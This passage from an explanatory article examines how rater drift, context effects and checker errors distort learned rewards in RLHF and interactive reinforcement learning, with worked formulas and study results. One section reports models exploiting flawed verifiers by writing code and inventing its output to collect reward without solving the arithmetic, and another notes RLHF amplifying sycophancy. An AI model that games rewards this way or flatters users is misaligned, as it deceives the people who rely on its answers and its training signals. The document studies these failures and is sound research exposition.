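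Other evaluations seem to rise with the evaluator's experience. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (O'Connor and Cheema, 2018) reports this for judges of a television dance competition, university teachers and people who rated short stories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, three dance judges' average scores rose over 20 seasons and 5,511 scores, and the average grade in 991 university course sections rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings of a course by the same teacher. On the usual American scale, that is about 0.02 grade points per offering, too little for a teacher to notice.

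O'Connor and Cheema used statistical adjustments to try to rule out improvements in the dancers and students, but the short-story study did not need them. In it, 168 students read and rated ten stories over two weeks, one per day in random order. They tended to rate each story higher than the one before, although the later stories were no better on average. They said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but did not believe their ratings had become more favourable.

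O'Connor and Cheema propose that people mistake the growing ease of rating for a quality of the item. If so, the later stories actually seemed better to the students, whose response function stayed the same. In a further study, the feeling of ease statistically accounted for part of the rise. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself, because anything else that increases with practice could produce a similar correlation. The explanation also cannot apply to all drift, since nine of Congdon and McQueen's ten raters became more severe.

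Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million film ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Among Koren's hypotheses are that better recommendations led people to films that suited them, and that Netflix changed the descriptions of the stars. People would have given five stars more readily if the description had changed from "superb movie" to "loved it". The average alone is not enough to tell whether people's impressions improved, as the first hypothesis implies, or the response function changed, as the second implies.

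To predict individual ratings, Koren starts with the overall average and adds a term for the user and a term for the film. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film and Joe gives 0.3 less than the average user, the prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. Koren then lets these terms change with time:

predicted rating = overall average + user term(*t*) + scale factor(*t*) × film term(*t*)

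user term(*t*) = constant + gradual trend + deviation for that day

film term(*t*) = constant + deviation for that period of about ten weeks

The user term is an offset, and each user's scale factor is a slope. The film term replaces the impression, as if everyone had the same impression of the film. To model the gradual trend, Koren takes the number of days before or after the user's average rating date, raises it to the power 0.4 and multiplies it by a number fitted to that user.

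Koren measured how well each version predicted ratings that he had not used to fit it:

| What the model allows to change with time | Root-mean-square error in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Film terms | 0.9771 |
| Film terms and gradual user trends | 0.9731 |
| The above and daily user deviations | 0.9605 |
| The above and users' scale factors | 0.9555 |

Adding the gradual trends reduced the error by 0.0040, and adding the daily deviations reduced it by a further 0.0126. Most of the change in users' offsets that helped prediction was therefore short-lived rather than drift. Koren suggests that these short-lived changes may reflect a user's mood, the influence of the day's ratings on each other, or someone else in the household using the account. Part of the improvement from the scale factors may be unrelated to time, because the simpler versions did not allow for lasting differences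 in slope between users.

The model cannot identify a drift that all users share. Without the scale factors, adding 0.2 to every user term and subtracting 0.2 from every film term in a given period leaves all predictions the same. Koren's fitting procedure penalises large values, and this penalty determines how such a change is divided between users and films. The model can detect that one user's ratings have fallen relative to other people's ratings of the same films, but not whether that user has become stricter or simply enjoys films less.

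Discarding old ratings to avoid drift also discards useful information. When Koren gave older ratings less weight, predictions became worse, because those ratings still contained information about people's tastes and which films are alike.

### When the rater is also the item

When patients rate their own pain or quality of life, an illness can change both their condition and the standard by which they judge it. Researchers call the second change "response shift". Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) defined it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and distinguished three causes. People may recalibrate the scale, give different weight to parts of life such as health and family, or come to mean something else by quality of life. Only recalibration is scale drift, because the other two change the criterion being rated.

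Suppose someone rates their back pain as 5 on a scale where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. They then have a kidney stone, which hurts more than anything they had imagined, and afterwards they rate the same back pain as 3. If their ratings are proportional to the pain, the worst pain they can imagine has become 5/3 times as great, and the slope of their response function has fallen by 40 percent.

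Patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report a stable quality of life. They may have lowered their standard, or they may have adapted and live as well as before. Some researchers want to abandon the term "response shift" because it covers both measurement error and real change in the patient's life.

Researchers cannot give a patient last year's pain to rate again, as they can with an essay or a video. They also cannot present states of health in random order or ask a second rater to feel the same pain. One substitute is the "then-test", in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment, from memory. The change in their ratings then splits into two parts:

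later rating − earlier rating = (later rating − then-test rating) + (then-test rating − earlier rating)

If the patient remembers their earlier condition accurately, the first bracket is the change in their condition by their current standard, and the second is the change in the standard. Suppose a patient rates their pain as 5 both before and after treatment, but now rates the earlier pain as 7. By the current standard, the pain has fallen 2 points, and the change in standard has hidden the improvement. But a patient who assumes the treatment helped may remember the earlier pain as worse than it was. They could then give the same three ratings even if neither the pain nor the standard had changed.

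## When rating errors cancel and when they change the learned reward

Drift, anchors and context effects all cause rating errors, but not every error changes what the learner does. If a rater scores every answer one point too low, the best answer still scores highest. A rater who is too strict mainly with long answers does harm, however, as happened with the chatbot that learned to give short ones.

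### Offsets and slopes

With the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original language model, the best policy has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use to train language models without a separate reward model:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows how an error in the reward changes it.

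Suppose a lenient rater adds the same amount *a* to the reward of every answer to a prompt. Since exp((r + a)/β) = exp(a/β) × exp(r/β), every answer's term and Z(x) grow by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount can differ between prompts, because Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same best policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. But the leniency cancels only if the reward model fits it as an effect of the prompt and not of some feature of the answers.

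A slope *b* does not cancel, but its effect is simple:

exp(b × r/β) = exp(r/(β/b))

If a rater's slope is b, training produces the same policy as it would with correct ratings and a penalty of β/b. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 6 and 4. With β = 1, training on the correct rewards makes the better answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. If a rater with a slope of ½ reduces the difference to one point, training makes the better answer only 2.7 times as likely, as if the penalty had doubled. Developers who choose β by trying several values will compensate for this without noticing.

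No single β can compensate when the slope varies between prompts. If raters use the whole scale for programming questions but only its middle for medical ones, training will change the programming answers more.

Without a penalty, a slope would do no harm, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. A slope matters whenever the size of a reward difference determines how strongly the policy favours one option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists every change to the reward that leaves one such kind of policy unchanged, and rescaling is not one of them.

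Some training methods remove the slope as well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes one such method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy produces several answers to each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes any offset and slope that all answers in the group share, apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator. The division also discards real information, because a group with tiny differences in quality counts as much as one with large differences.

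An experiment with human labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) supports the idea that a shared shift, though systematic, does little damage. The labels record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, on seven levels from −3 to +3, and the reward model learns the boundaries between these levels together with the rewards. With the original labels, the average RewardBench score was 0.843. When labels were moved by one level, it stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label affected, because the boundaries moved with the labels.

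### Rewards given at every step

Robots and game-playing programs often receive a reward after each step, and they learn to maximise the total over an episode, meaning one attempt at the task. If a rater's offset adds *c* to every step, then

new total = old total + c × number of steps

If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant offset to the reward at every step changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the policy can influence episode length, a positive offset favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter ones.

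Suppose a robot should walk to a door and each step deserves −1. The direct route of 5 steps totals −5, and a detour of 20 steps totals −20. If the rater's offset is 2 points too high, each step earns +1, so the detour scores higher, with +20 against +5 for the direct route. Suppose a different robot should stay upright as long as possible and each step deserves +1. With an offset of −2, each step earns −1, and the best policy is to fall over at once.

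In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in programs that learn by imitating an expert. A second program rewards each of the learner's steps according to how closely it resembles the expert's behaviour, and one common formula for this reward is never negative. In their example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps. The learner could instead take the first step, go back, and then walk to the goal.

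Their learner discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 for each step of delay. The loop is worse than the direct route only if the reward for the first step is below about 2 percent of the reward for the last. In the example it is 63 percent, so the loop has the higher discounted return.

Their remedy is to let the program learn a reward for the state after the episode's end, which usually counts as zero. We can see why this helps by adding the constant to every step for ever, including after the end. Each episode then gains

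c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

whatever its length, and the constant cancels again.

Experiments show both kinds of failure. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), learners with only positive rewards failed to learn the tasks, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when an episode could end early only through success. When it could also end early in other ways, they led to shorter episodes and fewer successes. A learner can also seem competent because its bias suits the task, so *DERAIL* (2020) tests learners on two versions of a small task, one where every step deserves +1 and one where every step deserves −1.

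People who train programs by hand tend to give positive rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, including eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear even ten lines in a game. The other person gave equal amounts.

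Knox and Stone then fitted a reward model to each of the 19 car trainers' feedback and trained new learners to maximise the total predicted reward. Without discounting, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The five undiscounted learners that Knox and Stone watched were all driving in circles. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than any route to the goal is worth. The original trainers had been teaching a program that considered only immediate reward, so they might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead.

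A chatbot avoids this problem if the reward model scores each complete answer once, because the offset is then added only once, regardless of the answer's length. If a reward model scored every sentence and the developers added up the scores, a positive offset would favour longer answers.

### What averaging removes

If *n* ratings of an answer have independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/n. With enough ratings, it practically disappears. But raters who work on the same day, under the same instructions or with the same set of answers may make similar errors. If every two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

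variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With 100 ratings and ρ = 0.1, the variance of the mean is 0.109σ², so the ratings are only about as informative as nine independent ones. Ten thousand ratings would be about as informative as ten independent ones. More ratings cannot reduce the variance below ρσ², the variance of the error that all the ratings share. If a whole team is strict on Thursday, more ratings from that day will have the same error, but ratings from other days would help average it out.

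Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges labelled items with known answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. People's errors may be less correlated, because language models often learn from similar text.

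Rating errors can also partly cancel when each answer has only one rating, because the reward model fits one function to many answers and so averages the errors on similar ones.

When a reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, random errors act like an offset and a slope. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *u* and rejects a right one with probability *v*, then

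expected reward = u + (1 − u − v) × correct reward

With u = 0.2 and v = 0.3, the slope is ½. A positive slope still pushes the learner in the right direction. At u = v = ½, the rewards contain no information, and if both are higher, the rewards favour wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. One language model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training without errors. Another collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, even though the slope was still positive, at 0.4. The average reward therefore doesn't fully determine how well a model learns, because noise also makes each training step less reliable, which affects some models more than others.

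The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread over the answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares errors that affect single answers with errors that affect the whole group of answers to a prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the results of up to 15 percent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 percent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A likely reason is that many groups contain only right or only wrong answers. If the checker reverses every result in such a group, the rewards remain equal and the learner has nothing to learn from them. If it reverses only one, the learner is trained on a difference in reward even though the answers are all right or all wrong.

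*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, with no safe level. The wrong labels were answers the model itself had given rather than random ones, so they rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make. This difference would explain why the finding seems to contradict the reassuring results.

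### Errors that look like quality

Suppose a reward model predicts ratings from a single feature *z*, such as length. Regression gives the feature this weight:

weight = Cov(rating, z)/Var(z)

Each rating is the answer's quality plus an error, so the weight splits in two:

weight = Cov(quality, z)/Var(z) + Cov(error, z)/Var(z)

The first part is the feature's correct weight. The second part is the error in the learned weight, which does not shrink as the number of ratings grows. It is zero only if the rating error has no linear relation to the feature.

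For example, suppose one of two raters scores answers one point lower than the other, and length has no effect on quality. If the stricter rater receives 80 percent of the long answers and 20 percent of the short ones, long answers score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points lower on average than short ones. Collecting more ratings this way would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't remove it.

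Errors in comparisons can also depend on features. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes people who choose between two clips of behaviour and are more likely to err when the clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. According to Gupta and Joshi, such errors can badly degrade a leading method for learning from noisy comparisons, and a method that doesn't try to remove noise often does better.

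Context effects produce the same problem when a learner improves between two rounds of rating. Suppose the early batch contains five answers with qualities 0 to 4, and a later batch, from an improved chatbot, contains five with qualities 4 to 8. People rate each batch from 1 to 5 by its own range. (Because the qualities are evenly spaced, range-frequency theory predicts these ratings whatever the weight of range and rank.)

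| Quality | Rating in early batch | Rating in later batch | Average rating | Straight line fitted to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 4 | – | 4 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 5 | – | 2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 6 | – | 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 7 | – | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 8 | – | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |

Within each batch, one more point of quality raises the rating by one point, so the slope should be 1. The line through all ten ratings has a slope of only ⅓. To see why, measure how far each quality lies from the overall average of 4. The squares of these distances add up to 60, of which 20 comes from differences within the batches and 40 from the difference between them. The slope within batches is 1. Between batches it is 0, because the average quality rises from 2 to 6 while the average rating stays at 3. The pooled slope is the weighted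 average:

(20/60) × 1 + (40/60) × 0 = ⅓

The more the chatbot improves, the smaller the slope becomes. If the batch averages were eight points apart instead of four, the slope would be 1/9.

A slope of ⅓ would be harmless if it applied to every aspect of quality, since it would have the same effect as tripling the penalty. But suppose quality is the sum of accuracy and tone, and only accuracy improved between the batches. If the raters again shift their scale by the whole improvement, regression gives tone its full weight of 1 but accuracy only ⅓, so the reward model undervalues the aspect that improved.

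A more flexible reward model does worse. If it can fit any curve, it learns the average rating at each quality, which is 4 for quality 3 and 2 for quality 5, so it scores the worse answer higher. If a policy now produces answers of quality 5, its score rises from 2 to 4 whether its answers get two points worse or two points better.

Both problems disappear if the developers add a term for each batch:

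rating = batch term + slope × quality

The best fit has batch terms of 1 and −3 and a slope of exactly 1. The regression now estimates the slope only from differences within batches, and the batch terms account for the four-point shift in the scale. To score new answers, the developers keep the slope and leave out the batch terms.

This repair depends on the range of quality in each batch. Quality 4 occurs in both, rated 5 in the earlier batch and 1 in the later one, so even a flexible model can join the two halves of the curve. If the later batch had started at quality 5, a model could join them only by assuming a straight line. If it had run from 4 to 12, people would have fit eight points of quality into the same five ratings, and the model would also need a separate slope for that batch.

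### Why training favours overestimates

A reward model's errors may average zero over all answers but be far from zero for the answers that training selects. Suppose a chatbot writes ten equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the model overestimates the highest-scoring answer by 1.5 points. With 100 answers the overestimate is 2.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. If the answers' true quality varies as much as the errors do, error accounts for half of the top answer's expected lead in score over the average answer.

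Training a policy has a similar effect, since the formula for π raises the probability of high-scoring answers exponentially. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what this does to any trait *g*, such as agreeing with a user's false belief:

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average on the right are over the original model's answers to the prompt. When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so the trait becomes more common if answers that have it receive higher rewards on average. If the original model always or never shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait's frequency does not change.

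When the penalty is weak, the highest rewards have the most influence on the trained model. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers contain a joke. Answers without jokes all have a reward of 0. Of the answers with jokes, nine in ten have a reward of −1, and the reward model overestimates the rest at +3. The average reward for answers with jokes is therefore −0.6, lower than for answers without. With β = 10, the share of answers with jokes falls slightly, from 50 to 49 percent. With β = 1, it rises to 70 percent, because the overestimated answers get a weight of exp(3) ≈ 20, which outweighs all the low scores. Developers who checked only the average reward for jokes would have expected the share to fall.

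In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a learner can find an error and repeat it. They trained two small language models on arithmetic problems and built different errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely affected the final result. Rejecting right answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

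Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost all of the models' wrong answers were soon of this kind. Improvement stalled because almost every answer earned the reward. In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stopped at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6 percent for an error-free checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The models had started to write code and make up its output, which earned the reward without any correct arithmetic.

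Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's error rate at the start of training does not predict the outcome, since a complete collapse can follow even a very low rate. The damage depended on how often the models already used a word it wrongly accepted and how much reward they gained by using it. Gupta and Joshi note that the models did not exploit the error when the checker accepted a word only half the time.

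These were automatic checkers with deliberately planted errors, but a reward model fitted to human ratings can behave the same way. Once it has learned from a few overrated answers to reward a certain phrase, it scores every new answer containing that phrase too high.

### Shifts in the raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this reasoning to raters who work under lasting strain. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater normally prefers the first of two answers, δ the change in that chance under strain, and *f* the share of judgements that people make under strain. Then

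observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

If p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, people choose the first answer 53 percent of the time instead of 50. The formula does not include the number of judgements, so collecting more only gives a more precise estimate of the 53 percent. The shift remains even if the raters' errors are independent. Correlation between raters does not change the average shift, but makes it harder to measure. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, an auditor would have only as much information as about 48 independent raters would provide.

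In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 53 percent corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by exp(0.12/β). If the two answers were equally likely before training, β = 1 gives a split of 53 to 47, the same as the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, the split is 77 to 23, so whether training amplifies the shift depends on the penalty β.

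The argument holds if there is such a shift, but nobody has measured one. The values of *f* and δ are illustrative. Most of the evidence that annotation work is distressing comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters prefer answers that validate a person's feelings at once and delay any advice. Their planned audit would start with a pilot study that gives 200 prompts to three successive training stages of one openly available model. The pilot would test whether the suspected style can be measured reliably and whether it is concentrated in answers to people in distress.

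Even a clear result would not show that the raters' state caused the shift, since developers may have wanted a warmer chatbot or used different training data. Researchers would need records of who rated what and when, or experiments that vary the raters' working conditions, to establish the cause. Reward models are usually checked by testing whether they predict ratings they were not fitted to, but this would not reveal the shift if the same raters supplied those ratings.

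### What large samples and random assignment can do

Developers can remove most of the bias from offsets by collecting many ratings and assigning answers to raters at random. If both the rater and the time of rating are random, a rater's strictness is unrelated to the answer's features, apart from chance correlations that become negligible in a large sample. The strict rater in the earlier example would get half of the long answers and half of the short ones, so the false penalty for length would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Differences in slope average out to one common slope.

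Random mixing would also solve the problem of the two batches. If people rated all ten answers together, from 1 to 5 by their common range of 0 to 8, the ratings would follow

rating = 1 + ½ × quality

The slope is still too small, but it is the same for all ten answers, and their order is right.

Random assignment works only if the error comes from the rater, the day or the surrounding set, and not from the answer itself. If a fifth of all judgements favour validating answers, random assignment spreads these judgements evenly over the prompts but leaves the average preference at 53 percent. Nor does it remove the effect of any other taste or blind spot that most raters share. It therefore does not answer Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, although it would stop strained raters from receiving mostly one kind of prompt.

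If developers assign whole batches at random instead of single answers, all answers in a batch share the rater's strictness on that day. The number of batches then has to be large for the errors to cancel, and a million ratings in ten batches may still leave a considerable bias.

The sample must include the kinds of answer that the trained policy will give. If the original model rarely writes a certain kind of answer, even a huge sample contains few ratings of it, and the reward model's errors on it can remain large. If the reward model overestimates those answers, training may then make them common.

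Finally, all the answers have to exist before the rating begins. Developers who collect new ratings as the policy improves cannot send next month's answers to this month's raters. Answer quality and rating time then change together, as in the two-batch example, and random assignment within each month cannot separate their effects.

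## What ratings collected for learning systems show

In the two-batch example, the ratings misled the learner because the raters' scale shifted with the quality of the answers. This can easily happen when people train a program live, since the program improves while they rate it.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

In 2001, Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room by treating its users' feedback as a reward to maximise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) identifies diminishing feedback as one difficulty. Such a program can't tell from a falling number of rewards whether its users are satisfied or have lost interest.

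Knox and Stone took a different approach in 2009 with TAMER, a method that learns to predict how much feedback the trainer would give for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, which removes the incentive to drive in circles as the learners in their later experiment did. People take time to react, so when decisions follow each other quickly, TAMER divides each piece of feedback among several recent actions.

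TAMER assumes that people give an action the same feedback whatever the program usually does. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. After every step, the person gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). For two episodes the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog showed the "alright" behaviour, a detour around the green squares. The table gives people's feedback on the first step of that detour.

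| How the dog had behaved before | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (took the detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. A reward model fitted to all three groups would give this step a value that depended on how many people had a badly behaved dog.

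The result need not be an error, though it looks like contrast with earlier items. Someone who teaches in stages may want to encourage a behaviour when it is an improvement and discourage it once the learner can do better. Their ratings would then be accurate measures of how much the dog had improved, so this would not be scale drift in the strict sense. But a reward model trained on those ratings as measures of quality would still be wrong.

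### Treating feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose interpreting feedback as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner would usually do:

advantage of action a in situation s = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. Suppose three actions have Q values of 1, 2 and 3. As the learner goes from almost always taking the worst action to almost always taking the best, V rises from about 1 to about 3, and the middle action's advantage falls from about +1 to about −1.

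The best action's advantage falls from +2 to 0 as the learner adopts it. This could explain why trainers give less feedback over time, although fatigue could too.

The dog experiment only partly fits this account. A dog that had taken the detour all along was doing what it usually did, so the step had an advantage of zero, yet people gave that dog the lowest average feedback. The dogs followed a fixed programme regardless of feedback, so perhaps people were losing patience with a dog that had already ignored them twice.

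The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It uses each piece of feedback to change the policy directly, without fitting a reward model:

change in policy parameters = learning rate × feedback × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes an action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely.

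In this basic form, a trainer's offset cancels on average. If a trainer adds the same constant to the feedback for every action in a situation, the average change gains a term proportional to

Σ π(a|s) × ∇ log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all actions. A trainer who becomes stricter therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction, and a smaller slope only makes the steps smaller. COACH also uses each rating only around the time the person gives it, so feedback given under an old standard doesn't have to be reconciled with feedback given under a new one.

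In a test on a small wheeled robot, one of the researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and received a single small reward. It then drove forward, because the small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. With COACH, any reward strengthens the action. These results come from a single trainer, who had helped to design COACH.

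*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presents a later version of COACH that restricts feedback to −1, 0 or 1, so trainers can indicate a direction but not a magnitude. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can learn a poor policy because it doesn't discount the future correctly. Their variant, E-COACH, converges whether the trainer's feedback is a reward, a right-or-wrong judgment, or an advantage.

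The proofs assume the trainer is consistent. E-COACH also credits each action with all the discounted feedback that follows it, so a constant offset adds up over the episode. This offset can favour longer or shorter episodes, as it does when a learner maximises rewards given at every step.

### Sorting clips into classes

Methods that store ratings and fit one reward model to all of them are more vulnerable to drift, because old ratings still affect the model after the rater's standard has changed. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method for simulated robots. People watch clips of one or two seconds and put each into a class such as "bad" or "good".

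The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip, and the method adds these up with discounting. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. For a clip with rescaled total R, the probability that a person puts it in class i is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − Bᵢ) × (R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and a larger k means less noise in people's labels. The probability is highest for the class whose boundaries enclose R. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, a clip at 0.5 has a 62 percent chance of landing in the middle class and a 19 percent chance for each neighbouring class. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible.

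The program sets the boundaries between classes to match how many clips people put in each one, so a rater's constant habits, such as rarely rating a clip "good", don't change the order of the clips.

But all the data share one set of boundaries, so if a rater's standard changes partway through, the boundaries fall between the old standard and the new one. Suppose a rater sees ten clips with qualities 1 to 10 in the morning and calls those from 6 upwards "good". In the afternoon they see ten more with the same qualities and call only those from 8 upwards "good". Eight of the twenty labels are "good", so if the reward model orders the clips correctly, the boundary falls between 6 and 7. Only two labels contradict it, the morning's 6 and the afternoon's 7.

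Drift does more damage if the learner has improved in the meantime. Suppose the afternoon's clips have qualities 11 to 20 and the rater calls only those from 16 upwards "good". Half the clips are "good" in each session, so the change in standard can't be detected from the proportions. The rater now labels clips of quality 11 to 15 "bad", although they are better than the morning's "good" clips of quality 6 to 10. No single quality boundary fits both sessions' labels, and a flexible reward model can fit them only by scoring the worse clips above the better ones.

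White and colleagues acknowledge that users may rate less consistently as their attention fades, and leave the effect to future work. In their study, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing clips in pairs. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Policies trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Half an hour may be long enough for a standard to shift, but the study didn't measure whether people's labels stayed stable, only how the policies performed and what people thought of the task.

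One of the researchers also tried two to eight classes on a simulated running robot, and learning worked better with three to seven than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to give each class a clear meaning when there are many, which fits the limits found in absolute identification. This evidence is weak because there was only one rater and three runs for each number of classes. The method can also be sensitive to its settings, according to *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

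*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) adds regression to the method. The reward model still predicts the class, but it also predicts a target that rises with the logarithm of the rating. The program learns how much weight to give each task. This combination outperformed the original method in six simulated environments.

If a rater starts giving every clip a lower number, the regression targets fall too, whereas movable boundaries could adjust for a constant shift. The experiments could not reveal this problem because a program with fixed boundaries generated all 2,000 ratings for each configuration early in training.

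### Scales that people choose themselves

R4, a method from Kharyal and colleagues, avoids boundaries. The program draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the squared difference between these ranks and people's ratings. It smooths the ranks slightly so that small changes in the reward model change them gradually.

They prove that with error-free ratings, the method finds exactly those reward functions that put the classes in the right order. A further analysis allows for rating errors but ignores the randomness in which clips the program draws. Under that analysis, the method still learns the right order if better clips receive higher ratings on average. This condition usually holds when mistakes are random. It fails for the improving learner in the previous example, because the rater labels clips of quality 11 to 15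 "bad" and the worse clips of quality 6 to 10 "good".

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. People chose their own number of classes, could extend the scale when they saw a clip worse than any before, and could skip clips they were unsure about. The study took about an hour per person. For each person and robot, the researchers drew 100 ratings at random and trained five reward models on them, each with its own policy.

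People used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes contained a single clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns (total reward under the environment's own reward function). These differences aren't necessarily inconsistency, since the instructions asked for slow, controlled movements as well as closeness to the target, and raters may weigh these differently from the built-in reward.

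The policies trained with R4 reached higher returns than those trained with the older rating-based method on the same ratings:

| Task | R4 | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

On Reacher, policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, which follow the built-in reward exactly. Kharyal and colleagues conclude that the method handles variable human feedback well. But the clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3 over episodes of the same length, so the trained policies apparently did worse than the average clip. The small gap is weaker support for the conclusion if neither set of policies learned the task well.

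The study's conditions also made problems from drift less likely. The clips came from a fixed collection, so they could not improve in response to the ratings. Each reward model learned from one person's ratings, so differences between people's scales could not distort it. People also reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Rating the same thing twice

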